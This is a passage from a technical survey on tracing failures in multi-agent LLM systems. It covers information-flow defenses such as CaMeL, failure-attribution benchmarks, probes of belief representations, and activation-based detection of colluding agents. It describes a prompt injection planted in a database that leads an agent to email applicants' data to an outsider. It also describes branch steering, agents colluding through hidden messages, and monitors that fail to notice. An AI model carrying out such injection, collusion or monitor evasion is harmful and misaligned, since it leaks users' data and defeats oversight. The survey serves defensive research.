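In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, a planning model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before any untrusted data arrives. A separate model without tools processes that data, and the software running the program tracks where each value came from and checks it before every tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from Python, such as error handling that can redirect a program, weaken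 CaMeL's guarantees, and recommends a simpler language designed for the purpose.

### Labels that disappear between agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the protection fails when one protected agent instructs another. In their example, an orchestrator got job applicants' records from a database agent, had them summarised, and put the summary in a message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the message as its user's request, so its planning model read untrusted text as trusted. An instruction planted in the database caused the notification agent to email the applicants' data to an outsider. The first two agents wrote the same programs with and without the planted text, so comparing those programs would not have revealed the attack.

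The researchers also proved that any hierarchy of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted tool can fail in this way if users can request plans that pass a tool's results from one agent to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions, which can't depend on any tool's output, and data, which keeps its labels and stays hidden from the receiver's planning model.

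MultiAgentDojo is a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Averaged over five models, attacks in this benchmark succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the unprotected successes came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection.

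The success rate fell by more than these differences might suggest. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for a team of agents, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Multi-CaMeL guarantees that untrusted data can't add steps to a plan, but the data can still determine which of the planned steps the system takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. If the coordinator's program merges a change on "approve" and returns it on "reject", a misled reviewer can cause a bad merge without violating the guarantee.

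FIDES has a similar limit, since it tracks data that moves between places but not information revealed by the choice of action. *SPA* (2026) covers such choices by adding a condition's label to every step that depends on that condition. It also keeps labels on stored items between requests, which the team's notes file would need. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a stronger property for agent programs in a small formal language. Roughly, changing secret inputs doesn't change the probability of anything an outsider can observe, except whether the program finishes. Costa and colleagues consider protection this strong too restrictive in practice, because an agent that had read anything secret could hardly use a public tool again.

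Many tools don't supply labels. *APPA* (2026) records the label established so far and lists the sources whose labels are still unknown, so that a missing label isn't treated as a trusted one.

### Removing labels that don't matter

The alternative to hiding data is to find out which inputs the model needed. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in three steps:

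1. Run the model on the full context and keep its reply.
2. Remove all documents above a certain label, such as everything untrusted, and measure how much less likely the same reply becomes.
3. If the drop is below a chosen tolerance, run the model again on the reduced context and return the new reply with the better label.

The third step makes the label safe even if an attacker has fooled the measurement in the second step, because the new reply comes from a call that never received the untrusted documents.

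On artificial questions about personal records, with 14 documents in each context, the method found exactly the right sets of documents 86% of the time. On pairs of news articles, one reliable and one not, Llama-2 7B found the better label in 57% of the cases where one existed, while the larger 70B model found it in only 39%. In a test with 40 agent conversations, half of which allowed a better label, the researchers report an improvement in more than 85% of cases.

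Siddiqui and colleagues' method is less suitable for explaining a past merge. If a trusted design note repeats a false claim from an untrusted page, the verdict from a rerun without the page correctly counts as trusted. This shows that the team could have reached that verdict without the page, but the original verdict may still have depended on it.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses attention instead of removal. It measures how strongly each attention head attends to each input while the model writes its reply. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples then uses these measurements to predict which inputs the reply used. In model calls from open-source programs, 12–14% of inputs had no visible effect on the output, so the crude rule of passing every input's label on to the output was right for most inputs to a single call. When allowed to miss about 1% of real flows, Sightline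 removed 44–66% of the false ones, depending on the model. On AgentDojo, with a larger allowance for misses, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and still blocked all 34 harmful tool calls in the test.

Errors that are rare in a single call can accumulate over a long run. If each link has an independent 1% chance of losing a real label, a chain of ten links loses it about 10% of the time. Language models also made most of the judgments about which inputs were "used" by reading the prompt and the reply, so an input that changed the reply without leaving a visible trace would count as unused.

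No attention threshold can reliably separate inputs that affect the output from those that don't. Xu and colleagues proved that an attention head can attend strongly to an input that has no effect. They also constructed an example where the attention to a word is only about two parts in a billion, but replacing that word with a different one would reverse the output. They found no real information flow with attention this low in their data. Gradients fail when the model is confident, because they shrink along with the probability of any other answer. If the reviewer gives "approve" a probability of 99.9%, the gradient may be close to zero even for the line that determined its answer.

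### Transfer entropy

Statistical measures estimate flow from patterns in the messages, without a record of who read what. The best known is transfer entropy, which Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. It measures how much one agent's past messages improve predictions of another agent's next message, beyond what the second agent's own past already provides. With one step of history:

T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ, Xₜ)

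H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the reviewer's next message is equally likely to be "approve" or "reject", and knowing the coder's last message removes all doubt about which it will be, the transfer entropy is one bit.

A shared prompt can also produce one bit of transfer entropy between agents that never communicate. Suppose a coin toss marks each ticket as urgent or routine. The coder sees the ticket first and writes a hurried message if it is urgent. The reviewer sees the same ticket one round later and does the same, without ever seeing the coder's message. The reviewer's past messages don't help predict its next one, but the coder's last message predicts it perfectly, so the transfer entropy is one bit. It falls to zero if the calculation also conditions on the ticket, but the investigator has to know that the ticket matters. A complete provenance graph avoids this problem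 because it has no path from the coder to the reviewer.

Shared weights make this problem worse. If every log comes from the same model, the weights are constant and can't create a correlation by themselves, but two copies of that model will tend to react to a ticket in the same way. If the investigator combines logs from teams that use different models, the choice of model also becomes a common cause. For example, the coder and the reviewer both write long messages in teams that use a wordy model.

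Transfer entropy can also miss real influence. If the coder always writes "all tests pass" and the reviewer always approves, neither message varies and transfer entropy is zero, even if the reviewer would reject any change without that sentence. Estimating it also takes a lot of data. Sorting messages into ten topics gives 1,000 combinations of Yₜ₊₁, Yₜ and Xₜ, while a run with ten rounds provides only nine transitions. Comparing messages over thousands of runs might suggest which links to test, but resampling a message tests its causal effect directly.

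### Is this a form of interpretability?

Tracking provenance has practical advantages over looking inside the networks. It needs no weights, works the same way for a closed model and a test runner, and takes little computation even when a run has thousands of steps. It is also enough to answer some questions. For example, if the planner's note never reached the reviewer, directly or indirectly, the investigator can rule it out as an influence on the reviewer.

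A graph narrows the search more when each agent sees only part of the conversation. If a reviewer agent receives only the code change and the test results, there are few direct inputs to check. But if every agent reads the whole conversation, every message has a path to every later one. The 3D-printing workflow has the same problem because each layer's decision feeds into the next. Souza and colleagues include a query that traces how one decision influenced later activities, but it follows only recorded links, so for an early layer it would return nearly everything that came afterwards.

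*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways to track labels through a model more precisely: estimating how much information each input contributes, changing inputs and observing the effect, and finding a faithful description of the mechanism inside the model. The second requires rerunning the model and the third requires access to its weights, both of which provenance was supposed to avoid.

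Provenance shows what could have affected a result but not why it did, so it is therefore reasonable to call it a coarse form of interpretability only for the first question. The graph of the bad merge is the same whether the reviewer overlooked the deletion or trusted the planner's note. These errors may need different fixes, since a better model might prevent the oversight, while a stricter rule about notes might prevent the misplaced trust. To find out which error occurred, the investigator has to rerun the reviewer or examine its activations.

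## From the execution log down to circuits

An investigator can look inside the reviewer's network to find out whether it failed to detect the deleted security check or relied on the planner's note. But an attribution graph explains one token on one prompt, and the team may have written thousands of tokens. The investigator therefore has to start with the log and narrow the search to a token worth explaining.

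### The stages of a trace

| Stage | What the investigator does | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Search the log | Rules out steps with provenance records and looks for errors in the rest | A shortlist of steps, each with a better action the agent could have taken |
| Rerun the team | Replaces each shortlisted message and compares merge rates | One message with a measured effect, and a pair of prompts with and without the suspected cause |
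| Find the decisive words | Resamples parts of the message | One position in the reply, and two tokens that lead to different outcomes |
| Open the call | Traces the difference between the two tokens' logits to features | Features to suppress in a final rerun of the team |

The pair of prompts is especially valuable because patching needs matched prompts, which agents' runs rarely provide. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* describes an attempt to create such pairs for an agent that browses websites. The researchers took the agent's chosen action off its list of options, hoping it would invent a nonexistent one. It did so in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step. In the code-review team, the investigator can stay within one call and change one line of the reviewer's prompt, preferably to a line with the same number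 of tokens.

The final rerun tests the whole chain. If suppressing the features during the reviewer's call doesn't change the merge rate, the features don't explain the merge, even if the attribution graph looks convincing.

### Searching the log

Many failures produce no error message to search for. In a 2026 evaluation suite also named *Maestro*, but separate from the framework described earlier, about 75% of failures were plausible-looking but unusable answers with no error signal.

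Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or nearly half an hour per log, and were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Each label names one agent and one step, called the decisive error. A mistake at step t is decisive if correcting it would have saved the run:

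Δ(t) = 1 if the original run fails and the corrected run succeeds, and 0 otherwise

If several steps qualify, the label goes to the earliest.

When GPT-4o searched the logs, the best method for identifying agents was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying steps was right 14.2% of the time. Giving the model the whole log worked best for agents, while showing it one step at a time usually worked best for steps. On logs of 93–130 steps, every method's step accuracy was close to zero. On the logs from a hand-built team, which were longer than the others, the whole-log method found the exact step about 4% of the time but came within five steps 43% of the time.

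By October 2026, accuracy at identifying the exact step responsible for a failure had risen considerably. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) prompted newer models directly. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) had a model convert the log into a graph of which steps used which information. The model then traced errors back from the failure and judged, for each of up to four candidate steps, whether repairing it would have saved the run. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) ran each log through an open model and trained a small network to rank the steps from that model's activations.

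The table shows how often each method found the exact step, in percent:

| Method | Generated teams (up to 10 steps) | Hand-built team (up to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Zheng and colleagues) | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Error-propagation graph (Liao and colleagues) | 50.0 | 32.8 |
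| ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | 45.4 | 33.3 |

The results in the last four rows are too close to rank. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for the hand-built team are consistent with a test set of 28 logs, in which one log changes the result by 3.6 percentage points. These tests also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

On newer benchmarks, ReCast found the exact step in 91% of logs on Who&When Pro and 84% on AFTraj-2K, but only 27–36% on TraceElephant, the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). For the two high scores, Jin and colleagues had trained it on other logs from the same benchmark. A random guess is also right more often on Who&When Pro, 26% of the time compared with 6–16% in their tests on Who&When.

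The search can return several candidate steps, because the reruns can test each one. On one part of TraceElephant, ReCast ranked the right step first in 36% of logs and among its top five in 78%. The logs are short, though, so five random guesses could include the right step up to about 60% of the time.

People seem to agree more readily on the kind of failure than on the step. MAST, a 2025 taxonomy, sorts failures into 14 types in three categories. Three annotators who independently labelled 15 runs reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the overlap between annotators' labels was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for specific ones. Knowing the type of failure, such as ignoring another agent's warning, can help researchers choose a replacement message to test, but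 it doesn't locate the step.

### When several steps could be the cause

A failure may not have a single step that caused it. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently labeled every step in 289 logs. They disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed a different step from one who thought they could reasonably start by writing code. When the researchers accepted several answers as valid and sampled each model repeatedly, the models' answers matched the experts' much better than earlier benchmarks had suggested.

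Some of the ambiguity comes from the definition of a decisive error. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the actions after the correction are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", whereas Jin and colleagues' version lets the system continue on its own. In the earlier case, the planner and the coder each tell the reviewer that the check has moved, and either claim is enough for approval. Correcting one claim and rerunning the team doesn't stop the merge, so no step is decisive unless trusting these claims counts as a mistake by the reviewer. But if the correction also repairs every later action, correcting the planner's claim prevents the merge, and the planner gets all the blame.

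Philosophers and computer scientists study such cases under the name actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised an influential definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl. In simplified form, a set of events caused an outcome if:

1. the events and the outcome both happened;
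2. changing the events would have prevented the outcome, with some other variables held at the values they had in the actual run;
3. no smaller set of events passes the test.

*A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) calls the comparison in the second condition the test of necessity. In the example, only the two claims together pass this test, so the pair is the cause and each claim is part of it.

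Holding variables at their actual values matters most when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose the coder was going to tell the reviewer that the check had moved, but left this out after seeing it in the planner's note. If an investigator deletes the note and reruns the team, the coder makes the claim and the merge still happens, so the note isn't decisive. Under Halpern's test, the investigator can delete the note but replay the coder's logged message, which doesn't contain the claim. The reviewer would then reject the change, so the note was a cause. The ordinary rerun is more useful for deciding how to repair the team, because it shows that deleting the note would not have prevented the merge.

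If the merge required both a careless edit by the coder and an oversight by the reviewer, both mistakes are decisive and both are causes under Halpern's definition. The benchmark would identify only the coder's mistake because it came first. This is a reasonable convention for scoring, but it could lead an investigator to examine the wrong model call.

*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) compares twelve definitions of actual causation, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's. It also discusses the NESS test, under which an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. By that test, each of the two claims is a separate cause.

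Random sampling also means that a corrected run has no single outcome. As calculated earlier, removing the planner's note lowers the merge rate from 69% to 48%, so one corrected run could easily end either way. To call the note decisive, an investigator has to choose how large a change in probability is enough.

The experts who labelled Who&When judged what a correction would have done without rerunning the teams. Liao and colleagues' method also relies on judgment, in this case a model's. High scores therefore show agreement with experts' opinions about causes, and the reruns are still needed to confirm those opinions.

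### Studies that reach the activations

Zheng and colleagues ran logs of failed runs through open models and trained linear probes to recognise the decisive error from the activations at the end of each step. These activations may not be those of the agent that failed. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompting identified the step containing the error in at most 14% of the shorter logs, while the probe identified it in 48%. The probe had the advantage of training on labelled logs.

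They also found attention heads that tended to attend to the faulty step, and other heads that influenced which step number the model wrote. Passing the first group's choice of step to the second group raised the same model's accuracy to 30%. This result is about how a model searches a log for a mistake, not why an agent made it. ReCast also uses the activations of a separate model.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, used the model that had acted, Llama-3.1-70B. They revealed the log to it one part at a time and measured how much each part raised the log-probability of the action:

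gain(i) = log P(action | parts 1 to i) − log P(action | parts 1 to i − 1)

They scored each sentence in the most influential parts by how much the action's probability fell without it and how well it alone supported the action. In one case, an assistant told to be very frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced this recommendation to a user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800.

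The top-ranked sentence matched one chosen by human annotators about 94% of the time, but the test covered only eight runs, and the annotators were also judging causes from the text. The order of the log affects the scores too. If the planner and coder make the same claim, the first to appear may receive most of the credit. The analysis stops at sentences and doesn't identify any features.

The web-agent study looks further inside the model that failed. Qwen2.5-7B chose actions from a list on live websites, and about a third of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list, which made the faulty steps easy to find. A probe predicted these failures before the agent wrote anything, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering the activations along a probe's direction fixed 85% of the failures and spoiled 7% of the valid actions.

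That success didn't lead to a circuit. Strengthening or weakening selected components fixed at most 8.9% of failures. Patching showed that the list of actions influenced the choice, but didn't show which property of the list mattered. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element and could recover it from its history, so corrupting the list didn't change the decision. The steering direction also lost much of its effect after a small change to the list's formatting in the prompt.

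The researchers have separately proposed a "chain of attribution" that combines behavioural and mechanistic analysis, and note that there are no benchmarks for mechanistic interpretability in agents. No published study appears to have traced a multi-agent team's failure from the execution log to a confirmed step, and then to a tested circuit in the agent responsible.

### From the bad merge to a feature

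A complete trace of the bad merge might go as follows, with invented results. Provenance records and a search of the log leave three possible causes: the planner's note, the coder's edit and the reviewer's verdict. As in the earlier example, the merge rate is 90% after "approve" and 20% after "reject", and removing the note lowers approvals from 70% to 40%. When the investigator holds the verdict fixed, removing the note does not change the merge rate, so the note acts through the reviewer's call. The investigator would then look for circuits in that call.

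Suppose all the reviewer's replies begin "The security check was" and continue with either "moved" or "removed". The reviewer approves the change 98% of the time after "moved" and 10% after "removed". The probability of "moved" is 68% with the planner's note and 34% without it. By the time the reviewer writes "approve", the verdict is almost certain, so the token to explain is "moved". The target is the difference between two logits:

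with the note: ln(0.68 / 0.32) ≈ 0.75  
without the note: ln(0.34 / 0.66) ≈ −0.66

The investigator then computes an attribution graph for this difference. Suppose the graph contains some features that respond to the deleted line and promote "removed", and others that respond to the note's claim about relocated code and promote "moved" more strongly. Then the network detected the deletion, but the note had a stronger effect on the output. If no deletion features had been active, the network would more likely have missed the deletion.

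Suppressing the relocation features lowers the logit difference to −0.30 and the probability of "moved" to about 43%, which implies an approval rate of 47% and a merge rate of 53%. The features would therefore account for about 16 of the 21 percentage points by which removing the note reduces the merge rate. To check this, the investigator suppresses the features during the reviewer's call and reruns the rest of the team. If the merge rate falls only to 65%, later words in the review have probably restored some of the note's influence.

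The explanation should also apply beyond this prompt. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog judges explanations by whether they help predict a model's behaviour on related inputs. For example, if misleading parameter names caused a coding error, renaming the parameters should prevent it. For the reviewer, a note that the check remains in place should reduce approvals, while changing the note's formatting should make little difference.

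### How errors multiply

Even fairly reliable stages can produce an unreliable trace. Suppose the search finds the right step 36% of the time, as ReCast did on part of TraceElephant, and the reruns give the right answer 95% of the time. Suppose the right words emerge 94% of the time, as in Qian and colleagues' test, and a useful attribution graph 25% of the time, as Lindsey and colleagues estimated for the prompts they tried. The chance of completing every stage is:

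0.36 × 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.25 ≈ 0.08

If the search passes on five steps and includes the right one 78% of the time, the chance rises to about 17%, but this takes more reruns. These rates come from different models and tasks, and the figure for the reruns is assumed, so the result is only an illustration.

Multiplying the rates also assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. This is unlikely, because a long run makes the log harder to search and often produces long prompts that are harder to trace. Suppose two stages each succeed 60% of the time on easy runs and 10% on hard ones, and half of all runs are easy. Each stage succeeds 35% of the time overall, so multiplying the rates gives about a 12% chance that both succeed. The true figure is 18.5%, but almost all of those successes are on easy runs.

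If the search picks out an irrelevant step, the reruns should show little or no effect, and the investigator has only lost time. A mistaken account of the features is more harmful because only the final rerun can expose it.

### One logit in place of a merge

Replacing "the merge happened" with a choice between "moved" and "removed" makes the problem suitable for an attribution graph, but it leaves out other routes to the merge. The words "The security check was" are fixed in the graph's input, so the graph can't explain why the reviewer discussed the check at all. If the planner's note also led the reviewer to skip the subject in some reviews and approve the change, the graph would not include that effect. Comparing the note's total effect on merges with its effect through the chosen token would show how much of the total the graph leaves out.

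Equal logit changes can also have very different effects on the merge rate. Lowering the logit of "approve" by 2 relative to "reject" reduces a 99% chance of approval to 93%, but a 70% chance to 24%. In the code-review team, the merge rate would fall by about 4 percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second. An investigator therefore has to convert the logit change into a change in merge rate before deciding whether it matters.

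Some causes don't correspond to any token. The bad merge also depended on a coordinator that usually accepts a single approval and on tests that never include an unauthorised user. These conditions are the same in both prompts, so comparing the prompts can't reveal them. Changing the merge rule or adding a test might still be the best fix.

### When the weights are closed

If the reviewer runs on a closed model, the investigator can still search the log and rerun the team. The investigator can also find the decisive words if the company's interface lets users write the beginning of a reply and have the model continue it. The probability of "moved" can be estimated by counting the replies that contain it, or with fewer calls if the company reports token probabilities.

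The trace ends at that word. If the reviewer mentions the deleted check when the note is missing, it can detect the deletion under those conditions. That result doesn't show whether the reviewer's network also detected the deletion in the original run but gave it less weight. Running the transcript through an open model would reveal that model's features, not the reviewer's.

A closed model elsewhere in the team leaves a smaller gap, as long as the agents communicate only through recorded text. If only the planner is closed, the investigator can still trace how its note affected the reviewer's network, but cannot identify the features that led the planner to write it.

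## What agents represent about one another

The reviewer's network might represent the planner's note that "the check has moved" as a fact about the code, so that deleting the old check looks harmless. Or it might represent the note as something the planner believes, which the code change in the same prompt could contradict.

When agents exchange only text, the reviewer's network must infer from its prompt the planner's goal, what information the coder has, and whose information is out of date. If the network forms such estimates, they represent the state of the group within a single model call. An investigator who could read and change them could tell whether a reviewer's mistake came from relying too much on the planner or from misreading the code.

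### Reading and steering beliefs

Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe and want "theory of mind". To look for it inside a network, researchers usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation vector x and estimates the probability that some statement is true:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best fit labelled examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The weights also define a direction in activation space. Steering adds a multiple of that direction to the activations during a forward pass to test whether the direction affects the output.

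The early studies used short stories. In one, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, which Noor either sees or doesn't. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

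Steering those heads towards "Noor believes this, but it is false" raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. Steering in random directions had almost no effect. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on false-belief questions also rose, from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which it got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. Much of DeepSeek's gain may therefore be a general shift towards answering that the character didn't notice.

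*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended the probing to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families. Even in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, a probe recovered the true state of the world with 95% accuracy. Probes for the character's belief were less accurate, at about 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 as a chat model raised probe accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

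The probes for characters' beliefs were also sensitive to wording. Adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered their accuracy, as did adding an unrelated second statement. Specifying that the question was about the end of the story should have helped, but it generally lowered accuracy too. Stating the character's initial belief outright was the only change that improved it. Probes for the true state of the world stayed at about 95% accuracy or higher.

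These models are now old, and van Duijn and colleagues report that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests. A correct answer can still come from a surface cue. The two versions of Noor's story differ in whether she "sees" or "does not see" the swap, and a model could learn to pick the earlier milk after "does not see" without tracking anyone's beliefs. Bortoletto and colleagues found that probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. This shows that the probes weren't just memorising examples, but a probe that relied on "does not see" would also fall to chance when trained on shuffled labels.

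A probe may also find information that the model never uses. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. Steering provides some evidence of use. When Bortoletto and colleagues steered Llama-2-13B-chat with a vector computed from the average difference between activations on correct and incorrect completions, the share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose from 47% to 91%.

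However, steering a model by pushing its activations along a direction can change the output even if the model rarely relies on that direction without steering. It may also have other effects. In a follow-up study of 1,000 belief scenarios, published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), steering increased hypothesis formation and inferences about emotion but reduced analytical questioning.

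### How a network looks up a belief

Swapping activations between two stories is a stricter test, because the experimenter can predict a specific wrong answer in advance. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3-70B-Instruct in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. Using a method called causal abstraction, they wrote down a simple causal model of the steps in tracking beliefs and checked whether swaps in the network had the effects it predicted.

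In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The network seems to answer it in four steps:

1. In layers 20–34, the words for each person and container carry a marker for their order in the story. Bob and the bottle are first, and Carla and the cup are second.
2. By layers 33–38, the word "coffee" carries copies of the markers for Carla and the cup, plus its own marker as the second drink.
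3. The question puts further copies of the markers for Carla and the cup at the last token of the prompt. Attention matches these with the copies stored at "coffee" and brings back the marker "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses that marker to fetch the word "coffee", which becomes the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. In each, the network stores a label beside a piece of information and later uses a matching label to retrieve that information. This suits a model that reads the story before the question.

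The test of step 4 used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. Copying last-token activations from this story into the original story after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the copied activations already contained the word. Copying activations from layers 34–52 consistently changed the answer to "beer", because the copied marker meant "first drink", which was beer in the original story. Neither story has "beer" as its correct answer, so this result is hard to explain unless the network uses the marker.

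The correct answer to what Bob believes the cup contains is "unknown", unless the story adds a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla. A third lookback handles that sentence. Swapping activations at the sentence alone changed the answer in layers 10–23, and swapping them at the question and answer tokens alone changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, only swapping both had an effect, since the two labels must match. An investigator who swapped activations at only one of the two places, and only in those middle layers, would wrongly conclude that the sentence didn't matter.

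The researchers also analysed two other models and extended the work to the stories about characters with false beliefs, such as Noor. But they studied only examples that the model had answered correctly, so the results don't explain its mistakes. The markers also depend on order of appearance, which is clear in a two-sentence story, but in a log that mentions the security check 15 times, it is much less clear which mention would count as first.

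Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." The models separated belief from fact where they processed the question, and this processing determined which colour they retrieved. The stored colour did not itself indicate whether it was a belief or a fact. If the reviewer's network works the same way, an investigator would have to examine what it retrieves when it writes the verdict, because a probe on the word "moved" in the planner's note wouldn't show whether the reviewer took the claim as fact.

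### From characters to partners

Answering questions about Noor differs from working with her. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) separates predicting what someone will do from planning how to change their mind, and notes that many researchers consider active interaction the most natural setting for theory of mind. As its title indicates, a model can persuade people without this kind of planning. Likewise, a coder may get its changes approved without representing the reviewer at all, by writing the sort of message that usually accompanies approved code.

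Conversations also make probes less reliable. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start and as non-factual a few turns later, or the reverse. Replaying a script written by a different model produced similar changes, so an agent's representations can shift even when it didn't write the messages itself. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. A probe that works on the reviewer's first message may therefore give wrong readings by the tenth, and should be tested on messages from late in a run.

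Some work on interacting agents predicts an agent's own behaviour instead of examining how it represents other agents. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) trains probes on a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B to predict how an agent will behave, then steers the agent along the same direction. There is much less evidence about how a model represents the particular agent it is talking to than about how it represents characters in stories.

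### Reading several agents together

If each agent's activations reveal something about its intentions, a monitor can compare activations across the team. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tried this on committees of four agents that discuss a case and vote. In half the runs, some agents had secret instructions to push the vote towards a particular option, and a private channel for coordinating. A linear probe scored how much each agent's activations resembled a colluder's.

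The researchers compared five ways to turn these readings into one number for the group:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score.
- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- The Asymmetry Probe combines the variance, range and mean of the scores with the Deception Split.
- Sorted Concatenation puts the agents' activation vectors in order of their scores and trains a second classifier on the combined vector.
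- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activation vectors are to one another.

Suppose two colluders score 2.0 and 1.8 while two honest agents score 0.2 and 0. The peak, or highest score, is 2.0. The split, which is the mean of the top two scores minus the mean of the bottom two, is 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8. If an honest committee discusses a fraud case and the subject raises everyone's score to 2.0, the peak is still 2.0 but the split is zero. The split works less well if three of the four agents collude, because it assumes two colluders. Rose and colleagues argue that no single method is known to be best when the size of the group and the strength of the signal are unknown, and none was best across all their tests.

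The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so chance is 0.5. After training only on committees, the best method for each of four models scored 0.99–1.00 on blackjack games in which two players secretly cooperated at counting cards. That is impressive transfer, but someone setting up a monitor wouldn't know in advance which method would work best.

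Agents can hide a message in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads only the transcript may miss it. Language models reading the blackjack transcripts could not tell colluding games from honest ones without examples. When given a few examples, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

Rose and colleagues also tested environments built by others, where agents colluded without being instructed to. In one environment, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes. The probes transferred only partly to these environments, so it is unclear what the probes had learned from the committees.

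### The instruction or the decision

Every colluder in the committee experiments had been told to collude, and no honest agent had, so a probe could do well by detecting the instruction rather than the collusion itself. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. They ran 2,500 committee discussions, mostly with Qwen3-14B, and 1,476 code reviews in which colluders tried to get flawed changes approved, including one that lacked an access check.

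A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A second published method, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe with refusers among the honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but the refusers' prompts also contained a note that they had declined. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages from the context and reran the model on the same public messages, most of the separation disappeared.

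They trained another probe on agents that all had the same prompt and could choose whether to join. Since the prompt was identical, this probe could not rely on the instruction. The table gives the AUROC of both on the committee task:

| Comparison | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
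| Agents that chose to join and agents that refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

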